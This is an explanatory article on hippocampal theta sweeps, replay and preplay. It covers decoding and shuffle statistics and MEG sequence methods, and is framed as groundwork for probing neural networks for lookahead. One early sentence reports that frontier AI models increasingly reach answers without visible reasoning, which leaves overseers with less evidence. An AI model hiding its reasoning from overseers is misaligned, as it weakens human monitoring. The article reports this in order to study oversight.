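# Searching Neural Networks for Lookahead Signatures Modeled on Hippocampal Sweeps

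## What is a hippocampal sweep, and why look for one in a neural network?

A rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze, turns left or right at the top and looks for food at the end of that arm. Electrodes in its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that mammals need for memory and navigation, pick up cells that fire when the rat is in particular places, such as halfway up the stem or in the left arm. Near the fork, cells that normally mark places further ahead fire one after another for a fraction of a second, in the order they would fire if the rat were already running down one of the arms. This brief run of firing is called a hippocampal sweep. A sweep down the other arm may follow shortly afterwards.

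Since Adam Johnson and David Redish published recordings of such sweeps in 2007, neuroscientists have disagreed about whether they show a rat weighing its options or just a pattern the circuit produces by habit. A similar question now arises for artificial neural networks. A network that plays a game or writes a sentence also chooses one option from several, and its output doesn't show whether it worked through the others first. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives an overseer who reads only the model's text less evidence of how it reached its answer.

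### Place cells and the theta cycle

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. The field is an average over many passes. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, stress that a cell's firing varies a good deal from one pass through the same spot to the next, and that on a straight track many place cells fire more when the animal runs in one direction. Still, with enough cells, a researcher can use a statistical model called a decoder to estimate which place the firing at any moment corresponds to. The decoded place is usually close to the rat's actual location, but during a sweep the two differ.

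Sweeps depend on when place cells fire relative to theta, a regular rhythm that dominates the electrical activity of a rat's hippocampus while the rat moves. One theta cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds (anywhere from 80 to 160). *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (Drieu and Zugaro, 2019) describes how the firing of place cells shifts within that cycle. When the rat enters a cell's place field, the cell fires late in the cycle. It fires a little earlier on each following cycle, and by the time the rat leaves the field, the cell is firing near the cycle's start.

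At one spot on the stem, three fields overlap. A rat there is about to leave cell A's field, is in the middle of B's and has just entered C's, so A fires early in the cycle, B in the middle and C late. Within an eighth of a second, the three cells fire in the order in which the rat reaches their fields, ending with the cell whose field lies mostly ahead. This sequence is called a theta sweep (many papers call it a theta sequence). The next cycle produces another sweep, starting slightly further on.

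On a straight stem, a sweep can go only one way. Where the path divides, Comrie and colleagues report that the firing late in the cycle represents one arm at a time, and can alternate between the left and right arms from cycle to cycle. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, decoded position from 157 to 747 hippocampal cells per rat and found that sweeps extended an average of 27 centimetres outward from the animal, roughly the length of a rat's body. A sweep can therefore cover the entrance to an arm, but on most mazes it won't reach the food.

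### Replay is a different event

When the rat stops to eat, groom or sleep, theta gives way to a different pattern. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes bursts of 40 to 120 milliseconds, called sharp-wave ripples, in which the hippocampus oscillates 140 to 250 times a second. Most replay happens during these ripples. In a replay, place cells fire in a sequence that traces a path through the maze while the animal stays where it is. A replay typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers its path about twenty times faster than the rat ran it.

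In forward replay, the cells fire in the same order as on the run, and in reverse replay they fire in the opposite order. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that ordinary running never produces the reversed sequence, because so many place cells on a track respond to only one direction of travel. Reverse replay therefore cannot be a simple playback of earlier activity. Drieu and Zugaro describe recordings in which forward replay tended to come just before a run and reverse replay just after the rat had reached its reward. A later experiment found more forward replay around short stops but no preference for either direction during longer rests, so the pattern may depend on the task.

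A rat that pauses at a fork can also produce replay, which is easy to mistake for a sweep. Both compress a path into a fraction of a second, and both can begin at the rat's position and run ahead of it. They differ partly in the state of the hippocampus, which shows theta during a sweep and a ripple during replay, and partly in which locations they cover. According to Drieu and Zugaro, theta sweeps always include the animal's current location and stay fairly close to it, whereas replay in an awake rat can span ten metres or more and can start away from the rat. Replay can even trace a path through another maze.

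An experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Drieu and Zugaro review, separates theta sweeps from awake replay more directly. The team silenced the medial septum, a region that helps to pace theta, in rats that had to alternate between maze arms after a delay. Theta sweeps broke down and the rats made more mistakes, but awake replay survived. Drieu and Zugaro caution that when theta is so weak, it is hard to measure where its cycles begin and end, and so to be certain what happened to the sweeps.

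Theta sweeps and replay are different but related. Drieu, Zugaro and colleagues carried rats around a track on a model train fitted with a small treadmill. When the treadmill was off, the rats' place fields were unchanged, but theta sweeps almost vanished and the hippocampus did not replay the journey in later sleep. Both were present when the treadmill was running. So place fields alone are not enough to produce sweeps, and sweeps seem to help form the sequences that replay later uses.

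### Looking both ways

At some choice points in a maze, a rat stops and turns its head towards one arm, then the other, and perhaps back again before choosing. Psychologists named this behaviour vicarious trial and error in the 1930s. Edward Tolman, one of the first to study it, thought the rat was trying out each option in memory instead of on foot. *The hippocampus and exploration* summarises the three phases he described. At first, a rat picks arms more or less at random and shows no vicarious trial and error. As it learns the task, the behaviour becomes frequent and the choices improve. The behaviour stops once performance peaks, but changing the rules of the task can bring it back.

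People do something similar. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, volunteers moved through a virtual maze and accepted or skipped a series of offers. When an offer was close to the limit of what they would accept, they paused longer, turned further and changed the direction of their turn more.

The behaviour also has some connection with the hippocampus. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) damaged the hippocampus in one group of rats and gave another a sham operation. When the food kept changing places, the rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately than the sham-operated rats. The sham-operated rats made more of these head movements before finding the reward than on repeat trials afterwards.

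All of this fits Tolman's idea, but it would fit equally well if the rats were simply unsure and their heads followed their attention. Vicarious trial and error is a physical behavior that may or may not accompany an internal comparison of possible futures. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) notes that an animal can also hold information about the future without visibly hesitating.

### Three ways to choose the same arm

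Suppose a rat is at the fork of a T-maze, with four food pellets in the right dish and two in the left. Each dish is two steps away, one into the arm and one to its end. Food now is better than food later, so we halve its value for each step of delay. A right turn is then worth 4 × ½ × ½ = 1 and a left turn is worth 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5, so the rat should go right. It can arrive at that choice in at least three ways.

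A rat can choose its turn by storing a value for each action. Suppose that over many runs it has learned a value of 1 for "turn right at the fork" and 0.5 for "turn left". At the fork, it takes the action with the larger value. These values don't represent the maze arm, the dish or the pellet. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, calls this method model-free. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* describes it as caching the long-run reward of an action without representing the steps that lead to it.

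It can also store predictions of where it will end up, and keep them apart from what those places are worth. This is the successor representation. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* gives the definition

M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ p(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s),

where the sum runs over all future steps t, p is the probability of being in state s′ after t steps when starting from s, and γ is the discount for each step (½ in this maze). M(s, s′) is thus the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is the sum, over all places, of M times the reward R found there. Taking M separately for each first move, a right turn gives 0.25 for the right dish, since the rat gets there once, two steps later. Multiply by four pellets and the value is 1. For the left turn it is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The rat built up these predictions on earlier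 runs, so all that remains to do at the fork is a multiplication.

The third way is to work out the consequences at the fork, which reinforcement learning researchers call model-based. The rat has stored only single steps, such as "a right turn leads into the right arm" and "the right arm leads to the right dish." It chains these steps, finds four pellets two steps away, and calculates a value of 1. It does the same for the left and gets 0.5. This is lookahead, which means computing possible future states or actions before choosing the current action. One might expect it to leave a trace such as a sweep down each arm.

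The methods give the same numbers and lead to the same turn, so an observer who sees only the rat's choices in this maze could not tell which method it uses, even after a thousand runs.

Changing the maze helps up to a point. An experimenter can empty the right-hand dish and carry the rat straight to it. Or she can leave the food in place, block the right-hand arm with a new wall, and set the rat down in that arm. In both cases the rat learns about the change without running there from the fork.

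| Method | What the rat has stored | Familiar maze | Right dish empty | Right arm blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | One number for each turn | Right | Right | Right |
| Successor representation | Future visits after each turn, and the reward at each place | Right | Left | Right |
| Working it out on the spot | Which place follows which, and the reward at each place | Right | Left | Left |

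With a successor representation (the middle row), the rat adjusts immediately when the value of a place changes, but its predictions still run through the new wall until it has made the trip again. People show a similar weakness. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments in which people had trouble adjusting when the connections between states changed.

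Even so, a rat that passes both tests has not necessarily looked ahead at the fork. It might have gone over the maze in its head during a rest, corrected its stored numbers, and then used them on the next run. The methods also overlap. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) presents a family of algorithms that produce model-based behaviour using temporal-difference learning, the standard model-free rule, which adjusts a stored prediction towards whatever the next step reveals. Finding out what happens at the moment of choice therefore requires examining internal activity as well as behaviour.

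### Looking inside a network

Looking for a sweep is easier in an artificial network than in a rat, at least in practice, because a researcher can record every unit and rerun the same choice as often as she likes, changing one detail each time.

She records the network's hidden states. A hidden state is a vector, or long list of numbers, that represents the network's internal activity at a given layer and step. In a network that steers through the T-maze, the interesting hidden states are those at the fork, before the network outputs its move.

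She can read the hidden states with a probe, a small model that she trains to recover a chosen property from them, such as which dish holds more food. A decoder does the same job for place cells. But a probe may be too capable. If the network's input already determines where the food is, the probe may learn to work out the answer from traces of that input, whether or not the network does so itself.

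Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs the network once with the food on the right and once with the food on the left, copies part of the activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the network's move changes. If it does, the copied activity has some effect on the choice. This doesn't show what the activity represents, because the patch may have carried over information about several things at once.

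These tools bear on different claims, which Sion's framework helps separate. The *content* claim is that the hidden states at the fork hold information about a future, such as what lies at the end of the right arm. The stronger *computation* claim is that the network works out this future step by step, from the turn to the arm to the dish. The *guidance* claim is that the result affects which way the network turns.

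None of the three implies the next. A network with a successor representation would have content at the fork that guides its choice, but it would do no step-by-step computation there. A network might also work through both arms step by step and then act on a stored habit, in which case the computation would not guide its choice. Information about the arm the network does not take is particularly hard to interpret, because there is no resulting behaviour to check it against.

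Negative results need the same care, because a probe that finds nothing has only been tried on one set of hidden states, with one method of reading them and a limited number of examples. The network may still hold the information in a form the probe cannot read, or at a layer nobody probed.

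## How is a sequence read out of spikes and told from chance?

Neuroscientists have long faced the problem of reading too much or too little into a probe. A researcher looking for a sweep or a replay starts with the times at which each recorded cell fired, which don't directly show a path. She has to decode positions from the spikes, judge how closely those positions resemble a path, and estimate how often activity that contains no path would resemble one just as closely. Several disputes about what the hippocampus does depend on how a laboratory handled one of these steps.

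### From spikes to positions

The standard tool is a Bayesian decoder. While the rat runs, the researcher measures how often each cell fires at each place. Later she counts the spikes in a short window and works backwards from the counts to the place. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, give the formula as

P(x | n) = C · P(x) · ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ · exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)),

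where x is a place on the track and n is the set of spike counts in the window, with nᵢ spikes from cell i. The rate fᵢ(x) is how fast cell i fires when the rat is at x, and τ is the length of the window in seconds. P(x) is the prior, or how probable each place was before the researcher looked at the spikes. The symbol ∏ multiplies over all the cells, Σ adds over them, and C scales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

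The formula assumes that cells fire independently and that each cell's spikes arrive at random around its average rate for that place (a Poisson process). The probability of nᵢ spikes from cell i is then proportional to fᵢ(x)^nᵢ · exp(−τ fᵢ(x)), and multiplying over the cells gives the expression above.

A simple example has three places and three cells. Each cell fires at 10 Hz (ten spikes a second) in its own place and at 1 Hz in the other two. In one window, the second cell fires once and the others stay silent. With a flat prior, place 2 gets a weight of 10, and places 1 and 3 get a weight of 1 each. The exponential term makes no difference because the three rates add up to 12 Hz in every place. So place 2 has a probability of 10/12, or 83%.

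If the second and third cells each fire once in the same window, places 2 and 3 each get a probability of 10/21, or about 48%. One more spike from the second cell raises place 2 to 90%. If those places were the entrances to the two arms of a T-maze, a single stray spike would move the estimate into one arm. This is one way a decoding error at the fork can pass for a sweep.

A window without spikes is also evidence about position. If a fourth cell also prefers place 3, the cells' combined firing rate is 22 Hz there and 13 Hz at each of the other two places. After 20 milliseconds of silence, the probability of place 3 drops to 29% and the others rise to 35% each, because spikes were more likely at place 3.

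A longer window collects more spikes but blurs any movement within it. In the examples in Pfeiffer's *The content of hippocampal “replay”* (2018), each window lasts 20 milliseconds and starts 5 milliseconds after the one before. Neighbouring windows therefore share three-quarters of their time, so their estimates will look alike whether or not the cells trace a path.

The decoder also always returns a place on the track, even when the cells represent another maze or nothing in particular, because its probabilities must sum to one over the places on that track. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, suggest adding a "not-on-track state" for such cases, but their own model doesn't have one.

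### Scoring the path

The decoded windows, placed side by side, form a grid with time on the horizontal axis, position on the vertical axis and a probability in each square. A replay of a run along the track appears as a diagonal band.

A researcher can score the band by laying straight lines across the grid, adding up the probability close to each one, and keeping the line with the highest total. Takigawa and colleagues summed the probability within 10 centimetres of each line and tried speeds from 1 to 50 metres a second. A straight line represents constant speed, so a replay that pauses or turns back scores poorly.

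The weighted correlation drops that assumption. It treats every square of the grid as a data point and counts it in proportion to its probability:

r = cov(x, t) / √(cov(x, x) · cov(t, t)), with cov(x, t) = Σ pᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(tⱼ − t̄) / Σ pᵢⱼ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of place i in window j, and x̄ and t̄ are averages weighted the same way. If the three cells in the example fire once each, in order, in three successive windows, r is 0.75. It is below 1 because the decoder assigns a probability of only 83% to the place of the cell that fired in each window. If the cells fire in the reverse order, r is −0.75.

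A rank-order correlation does not need a decoder. The researcher ranks the cells by the position of their place fields, ranks their spikes by time, and calculates ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a spike's two ranks and n is the number of spikes. Some laboratories also limit the jump distance, which is how far the decoded position moves between neighbouring windows, typically to 40% of the track.

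Wu and Wei simulated replays of known speed and coherence, and found that the correlation, the slope of the line and the largest jump each depended on both. In practice, fast replays tend to pass the tests even when they are less coherent.

### How often would chance do as well?

Three cells can fire in six orders, and two of those, forward and reverse, are perfect sequences. Three cells that have nothing to do with a path will therefore appear to trace one 2 times in 6. With six cells, the chance falls to 2 in 720, which is why laboratories require a minimum number of active cells. Takigawa and colleagues set the minimum at five, for which the chance is 2 in 120. But real events are rarely perfect sequences, and many more random orders pass a looser standard. Of the 120 possible orders of five cells, 16 have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other.

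A recording also contains many bursts of firing, so some will pass a test by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 bursts, none of which contains a sequence, and accepts any burst that scores higher than 95% of its scrambled copies. About 50 will pass. If she tests each burst against two tracks, nearly 100 will. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 do contain sequences and the test catches them all. About 40 of the other 800 will also pass, so one in six of her 240 "replays" will be false, and she can't tell which.

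The scrambled copies come from a shuffle test. In the three-window example, the windows can be put in six orders, which score 0.75, 0.375 twice, −0.375 twice and −0.75. If direction is ignored, two of the six scores match the original, so even a perfect three-step sequence can't pass this test at the 5% level. Real events have more windows and so far more possible orders. Takigawa and colleagues drew 1,000 scrambled copies of each event for each kind of shuffle.

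Which kind of shuffle to use is a harder question, because each keeps some features of the data and destroys others.

| Shuffle | What the researcher does | What survives | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-train shift | Slides each cell's spikes in time by a separate random amount | Each cell's firing pattern and place field | Timing between cells |
| Place-field shift | Slides each cell's place field along the track by a separate random amount | All spike timing | The order of the fields along the track |
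| Cell-identity swap | Pairs each cell's spikes with another cell's place field | Every spike train and every field | The match between cells and places |
| Position shift | Slides the decoded positions in each window by a separate random amount | The spikes, and how sharply each window picks out a place | Continuity between windows |
| Time-window permutation | Puts the windows in random order | The contents of each window | The order of the windows, and the smoothness of each cell's firing |

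Place cells often fire in bursts that run across several windows, so the decoded position changes smoothly even in an event that contains no path. Permuting the windows breaks up the bursts along with the order. The shuffled copies then look less like paths than real pathless activity does, which makes the original event look better by comparison. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues similarly argue that shuffles that split one cell's spikes among several cells accept too many events, because they wrongly assume that spikes are independent. One remedy is to accept only events that pass several different shuffles.

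### No answer key

A laboratory can't directly check whether its detector is right about a sleeping rat, because there is no independent record of which path the rat was replaying. One way around this is to test the detector on simulated data. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* (2016) uses artificial spike trains with 40 replays planted at known times. It scores the detector partly by the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses. A detector with 30 correct detections, 10 false alarms and 10 misses would score 0.6. The weakness of this method is that simulated spikes may be easier to decode than real ones.

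Takigawa and colleagues used real recordings from five rats running on two new tracks. To estimate false alarms, they swapped cell identities, which should leave no true sequences, and ran each detector on the swapped data. With the threshold nominally at 5%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 18%, depending on the method. A rank-order correlation that used every spike gave about 17%, because spikes in a burst are not independent evidence. Keeping only the middle spike from each cell lowered the rate to about 5%.

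With two tracks, a reported replay can be checked a second way. When a detector reports a replay of track 1, researchers can decode the event again without using spike order and see whether track 1 is also the more probable track overall. The team used only cells with place fields on both tracks, so that neither track had an advantage. Real events passed this check. For scrambled events, the two results agreed on the track only at chance level, even when a stricter threshold raised their sequence scores, so a high sequence score by itself is poor evidence of replay.

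Once the team had adjusted every threshold to give 5% false alarms, the ranking of the methods changed. For replays during pauses on the track, a detector with one shuffle had accepted about 50% of candidate events and a detector with two shuffles about 40%. After the adjustment, they accepted 32% and 35%, so the one-shuffle detector's earlier lead had come from false alarms.

This check evaluates a collection of events as a whole, so it can't certify any one of them, and it confirms which track the cells represented but not the order. A 2020 review by van der Meer, Kemere and Diba discusses a further problem that arises when testing whether a rat replays the left arm more than the right, rather than whether it replays anything at all. If the electrodes happen to pick up more cells with fields in the left arm, the decoder will find more left-arm replays even when the hippocampus replays both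 arms equally.

### Letting the represented position move

A standard decoder treats each window as if the others didn't exist, and leaves the search for a path to a later step. A state-space decoder combines the two. It starts from the position estimated a moment ago, applies a rule for how that position might have moved, and then corrects the prediction with the new spikes:

P(xₜ | n₁…nₜ) ∝ P(nₜ | xₜ) · Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ₋₁ | n₁…nₜ₋₁),

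where the sum runs over all the places the position could have come from. In the three-cell example, a silent window sends the standard decoder back to one-third for each place. A state-space decoder whose rule is "stay put" would keep place 2 at 83%.

Because earlier estimates carry over, the windows can be very short. Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues used 2-millisecond windows in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds* (2021). They note that with 20-millisecond windows and 3-centimetre position bins, the decoded speed can change only in steps of 1.5 metres a second. Their decoder can switch between three rules from one window to the next. Under the stationary rule, the position does not change. Under the continuous rule, it takes a random step, usually of less than 5 centimetres. Under the fragmented rule, it can land anywhere on the track, so the decoder explicitly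 models disorder. The chance of keeping the same rule in the next window is 0.98, so a rule lasts 50 windows, or 100 milliseconds, on average. The decoder also uses later spikes to revise earlier estimates.

The method works for theta sweeps as well as replay. *Dynamic synchronization between hippocampal representations and stepping* (2023) applies it to running rats and shortens the average duration of a rule to 62.5 milliseconds, about half a theta cycle. Wu and Wei observe that analyses of theta sweeps have typically used a slope averaged over many cycles, which can't show what happened in any single cycle. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) used state-space decoding to follow replay in an eight-arm maze in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*.

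Denovellis and colleagues decoded 25,844 ripples from ten rats and found what they called spatially coherent content in 86% of them, whereas earlier studies had found replay in 5% to 45% of ripples. Only 17% of the decoded ripples included a stretch of the fast, continuous movement that a line fit is meant to detect. The most common kind of event moved at less than a metre a second, about as fast as a rat walks, and many others stayed at one place.

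How much of that slow activity appears real depends on which shuffle it is compared with. When the team completely scrambled the link between spikes and positions, the decoder could classify only 9% of ripples. After a gentler shuffle that kept the local structure of the spike trains, the decoder still found coherent content in 71% and 63% of events in two sessions, compared with 99% and 95% in the real data.

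Wu and Wei press this objection by applying their own model to recordings published by Pfeiffer and Foster in 2015. The decoded position was stationary for more than 50 milliseconds in 53% of awake ripples. The same was true of 56% of events after a time-window permutation, and 44% after either a cell-identity swap or a place-field shift. They conclude that only about 5% of ripples are truly stationary. A few cells that keep firing, or an uneven spread of place fields, could keep the decoded position in one spot without meaningfully representing it. In awake rats, the events that moved averaged 4.7 metres a second, about nine times the rats' running speed.

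### Does replay wander or keep its heading?

The rule for movement also affects how distance grows with time. If a walker tosses a coin before each step to decide between left and right, many of her steps cancel out, so taking four times as many steps typically gets her only twice as far from where she started. A walker who keeps to one direction gets four times as far. On a graph of distance against time with logarithmic axes, the slope is 0.5 for the coin-tosser, whose path physicists call diffusion or Brownian motion, and 1 for the steady walker.

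Stella and colleagues (2019) reported that replay had a slope close to 0.5 in rats sleeping after foraging in an open arena. For awake replay in open arenas, however, Krause and Drugowitsch (2022) found that models fitted better when they included momentum, so that each step tends to repeat the speed and direction of the last.

Wu and Wei tested the question on straight tracks. In their model, the represented position z changes by dz = λdt + σdW, where λ is a steady drift, σ sets the size of the random steps and dW is random noise. The average squared distance after a time Δt is (λΔt)² + σ²Δt. With a drift of 4 metres a second and σ at 0.8, drift contributes 4 centimetres over 10 milliseconds and the random steps contribute 8. Over 100 milliseconds, they contribute 40 and 25 centimetres. Diffusion can therefore dominate at short times and drift at longer ones, a change that can't be seen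 from a single slope.

For events that moved, the slope was 0.89 in awake rats and 0.75 in sleep, both too steep for a random walk. When Wu and Wei pooled all the sleep events, including the stationary and disordered ones, the slope fell to 0.57. They suggest a similar mixture might explain the open-arena result, though they haven't reanalysed those data. Selecting the events that moved could favour steady ones, because their model sometimes misclassifies a slow random walk as a stationary event. But simulated random walks put through the same analysis gave much lower speeds than the rats' events did. Steady drift is also hard to distinguish from momentum on a straight track. The evidence that replay keeps its heading is therefore fairly good for awake rats and weaker for sleep.

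A random walk needs no destination and could arise in a circuit where cells for neighbouring places excite one another, which would not count as planning a route. A steady heading is only slightly better evidence of planning. Wu and Wei point to network models in which cells become less excitable after firing, and this alone can produce stationary, diffusive or faster-spreading sequences.

### Sequences before experience

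In 2011 Dragoi and Tonegawa reported that place cells in resting animals fired in sequences that matched a track the animals had not yet visited. They called this preplay. If they were right, a sequence can match a route without being a memory or forecast of it. The hippocampus might keep ready-made sequences and assign places to them when the animal visits those places.

*Development of schemas revealed by prior experience and NMDA receptor knock-out* describes how such a test works. The researcher records the animal at rest, lets it run on a new track, and lists the cells in the order of their place fields there. She then calculates the rank-order correlation between that list and the firing order in each burst from the rest period. A burst counts as preplay if its correlation exceeds the 97.5th percentile of 100 shuffled cell orders. With so few shuffles, the threshold depends on only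 the two or three highest shuffled correlations. *Internal operations in the hippocampus* (2013) reports an average absolute correlation of about 0.75 for preplay and replay. Random orders of five cells often come close to that value, so the average means little without the number of cells and the number of events that failed the test.

Silva, Feng and Foster (2015) disputed preplay on statistical grounds, finding no more sequences before experience than expected by chance. Takigawa and colleagues later reached the same result with every detector they tried. After they matched the detectors' false-alarm rates, about 10% of the 8,485 events recorded before the rats saw either track passed as sequences, which is the rate chance predicts for two tracks. These events also did not favour the track that their sequence supposedly matched.

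Wu and Wei may have found why laboratories disagree about preplay. They tested 6,749 ripples from before the first run against three shuffles. Preplay was highly significant against a time-window permutation, but absent against a cell-identity swap or a place-field shift. The time-window permutation is the easiest of the three to beat because it also breaks up bursts. Even against that shuffle, sequences longer than 100 milliseconds exceeded chance in only 0.6% of ripples before experience, compared with 16% in awake rats and 4% in later sleep.

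The idea still has support. *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics* (2024) reports preplay of a straight track in young rats that had grown up inside spheres, which makes it hard to argue that they were replaying a similar track from their past. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (2024) proposes a mechanism based on a simulated network, in which random connections arranged in overlapping clusters produce preplay without a built-in map. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015) describes an intermediate case, in which rats could see a baited arm and sequences for that arm appeared before they had entered it. Those rats had some information about the arm, so the sequences could be a form of anticipation. For a track the animal has never seen, the most likely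 interpretation is that cells are weakly coordinated before experience, and that full-length preplay is rare if it exists at all.

### Sequences in human recordings

Researchers can seldom put electrodes in a healthy person's hippocampus, but they can use magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head every few milliseconds, but it can't pick out single cells. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding sequences in such data.

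Suppose a volunteer has learned that four pictures come in the order A, B, C, D. The researcher first shows the pictures in random order and trains a separate classifier to recognise each one from brain activity about 200 milliseconds after it appears. She then runs the four classifiers on a recording of the volunteer at rest. Their output is a table X, with a row for each moment and a column for each picture.

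She next measures whether activity for one picture predicts activity for another a short time later. For a delay Δt, she fits

X(t + Δt) = X(t)β,

where β is a 4 × 4 table and the entry in row A, column B measures how well A now predicts B after the delay. All four pictures go into the same regression, so that an effect of C doesn't get credited to A.

A second regression compares β with the order the volunteer learned. It fits β as a weighted sum of templates: a forward template with ones at A→B, B→C and C→D, a backward template with the same steps reversed, a template for each picture predicting itself, and a constant. The weight on the forward template is called forward "sequenceness". If the three learned steps are 0.3 in β and all other steps between different pictures are 0.1, forward sequenceness is 0.2.

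To test the result, the researcher shuffles the labels of the pictures and repeats the second regression. Four pictures have only 24 possible labellings, so even a perfect result can't have a p-value below 1 in 24. She must also allow for the number of delays she tries. *Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia* (2021) uses 60 delays, from 10 to 600 milliseconds in steps of 10, and about three of them would look significant by chance at the 5% level. In TDLM, the researcher therefore compares the result with the highest sequenceness that each shuffle produces at any delay.

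Sequenceness is an average over a whole period, and the basic version only adds up single steps. If A→B occurred in the first minute and B→C in the fifth, the score would be the same as if the volunteer had run through the full order. So a positive result shows that pairs of pictures tend to follow one another at a certain delay. For example, in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found forward sequenceness at about 70 milliseconds while people prepared to choose.

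The main published criticism is *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (Kern, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). Raymond Dolan, who helped develop TDLM, is a co-author. The team looked for replay in 21 people during eight minutes of rest after they had learned links between ten pictures. The classifiers worked reasonably well, picking the right picture 42% of the time when chance was 10%, but the team found no significant sequenceness.

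To test whether TDLM could have missed real replay, the researchers took recordings from before the volunteers had seen any pictures and inserted artificial replays, built from each person's own responses to the pictures. TDLM detected the replays only when there were about 80 a minute, and they passed its stricter threshold only at about 130 a minute. In recordings from inside the human brain, ripples occur 1.5 to 4 times a minute at rest. If replay occurred at a similar rate in this study, TDLM would almost certainly have missed it.

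Earlier simulations had been more encouraging. In a fully artificial recording, Kern and colleagues passed the stricter threshold with only 13 replays a minute. But in such recordings the pictures are much easier to tell apart, and the background lacks the brain's own rhythms, which can look like a sequence. If the classifiers for A and B both rise and fall ten times a second, with B running 40 milliseconds behind A, then A will seem to predict B at 40 milliseconds although nothing was replayed. Even with no replay inserted, some volunteers had higher sequenceness than others did with 160 replays a minute. A correlation between a person's sequenceness and their memory is therefore hard to trust in the usual sample of 20 to 40 people.

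This doesn't refute the positive findings. Human replay may come in bursts, and a study of only the few seconds before a choice doesn't need replay to stay frequent for eight minutes. The sequences that MEG detects may not accompany hippocampal ripples at all, in which case the ripple rate is the wrong benchmark. The same volunteers had shown sequenceness while recalling the pictures. Still, future studies that find replay at rest need to estimate how many replays their result implies, as Kern and colleagues recommend.

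## Do sweeps at a fork show deliberation, or a rhythm of the circuit?

For their 2007 paper, Johnson and Redish recorded from CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, while rats chose between turns that led to food. When a rat paused at a choice point, the decoded position ran down one arm, then down the other. The decoded position was ahead of the rat more often than behind it, so these events weren't mainly repeats of the path the rat had just taken. The recordings showed strong theta and no sharp-wave ripples, which distinguishes the events from replay. Similar sweeps appeared when a rat was correcting a wrong turn.

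Experience changed the sweeps on a maze where the same turn stayed correct all session. On early laps, they went down both arms. Later they went mostly towards the side the rat was about to choose, and later still the decoded position stayed very close to the rat's actual position. Tolman described a similar progression for vicarious trial and error.

The length of a sweep also varies with where the rat is going. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (2015), Andrew Wikenheiser and Redish had rats run laps of a circular track with several feeders. At each feeder, a rat could wait for food or skip to the next one. Sweeps reached further ahead when the rat was setting off for a more distant feeder.

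This is roughly what we would expect if the rat were trying out its options in memory. But the recordings show only that the hippocampus represents places ahead, which is the content claim. They don't show that the rat compares those places or that the comparison affects its turn. The circuit might sweep left and right all the time, including at forks, where left and right happen to be the options. To separate these explanations, researchers have looked at how well sweeps predict the rat's choice and at what sweeps do where the rat has no choice to make.

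### Both arms, but no forecast

In 2020 Kay and colleagues reported that sweeps on the stem of a maze switched regularly between the left and right arms from one theta cycle to the next. The arm the cells represented did not predict the arm the rat took.

Strictly alternating sweeps would be of little use for predicting which way the rat will go. If the approach to the fork lasts one second and contains eight theta cycles, every trial will have four left sweeps and four right sweeps, whichever arm the rat chooses. Only their order could differ, such as which arm comes last.

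This doesn't rule out deliberation, since a shopper comparing two coats looks at both, and the number of looks may not predict which one she will buy. But it removes the simplest evidence that the sweeps matter to the choice, and researchers have since looked for such evidence outside the hippocampus.

Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021), in *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of nine rats. The prefrontal cortex helps animals hold information in mind and choose between actions. The rats learned a W-shaped maze in eight sessions in one day. A rat leaving the central arm had to enter the side arm it had not just visited, and by the last session the rats chose correctly 81% of the time.

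Before the fork, hippocampal sweeps covered the arm the rat would choose and the other arm about equally often, and this was also true of the last sweep on the stem. The prefrontal cortex produced its own sequences within theta cycles. These mostly matched the arm the rat went on to take, well enough to predict its choice on single trials. After the fork, sequences in both regions mostly followed the chosen arm.

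The two regions sometimes produced sequences in the same cycle. The prefrontal sequence then tended to cover the same arm as the hippocampal sweep, but only when that was the arm the rat would choose. One interpretation is that the hippocampus generates the options and the prefrontal cortex selects among them.

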